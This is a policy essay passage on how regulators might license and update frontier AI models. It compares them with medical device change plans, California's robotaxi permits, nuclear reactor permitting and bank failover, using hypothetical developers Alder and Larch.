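Medical device regulation offers a partial solution. Since 2022, a company has been able to get advance approval for a plan describing how it will change a device and test each change. Alder could then retrain its X-ray reader within the plan without a new application. This works because the X-ray reader has one task and Alder can measure its accuracy. Larch couldn't list the changes it expected in a model that does thousands of different tasks.

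Driverless cars are a closer match. California expects companies to update their software at least once a year, and more often if safety requires it. A company needs new approval to operate beyond the conditions in its permit, for example in a new area, according to a letter from the state's utilities commission (CPUC, 2026). An AI permit could also be tied to conditions of use instead of a particular set of weights. Larch could then release improved models without new approval, but would need approval before giving them access to bank accounts or removing the biology filters.

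This approach misses cases where a new model is more dangerous but its conditions of use stay the same. Unlike a car, which keeps the same basic function after a software update, an assistant that could barely write exploit code in March may do it expertly in September. The permit should therefore also require a new review whenever a model crosses a stated score on a test of dangerous abilities.

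California also makes self-driving car companies earn permission in stages. A standard-sized car must drive 50,000 miles with a person at the wheel before the company can test it without one. AI developers can do something similar by giving trusted partners access first, but this reveals less about a model than supervised driving reveals about a car. Test cars encounter hazards such as construction zones in ordinary driving, but trusted partners don't include the criminals who might misuse a model, so regulators would need people to attack it deliberately during the trial.

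Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly, so officials could compare their crashes with those of human drivers. AI regulators can't wait for enough AI-assisted biological attacks to calculate a rate, so they will have to rely more on tests. That makes access to the test data and a chance to dispute it more important for Larch than for a robotaxi company.

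Inspectors can check some safeguards modeled on nuclear regulation without predicting everything a model might do. Mark and Scher compare a reactor's accident-prevention systems to isolating a model from outside networks and preventing theft of its weights. They also note that the nuclear regulator has traditionally required one permit to build a plant and another to run it. Separate permits would be harder to adopt for AI training, because a reactor takes years to build, which leaves plenty of time for hearings, while Larch's training run takes 30 days.

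The government protected Silicon Valley Bank's customers by running a replacement bank. It lacks the staff and probably the chips to run Larch's model, but it could require each large developer to keep an older, approved model ready, so that a hospital could switch to it on the day officials suspended the new one.
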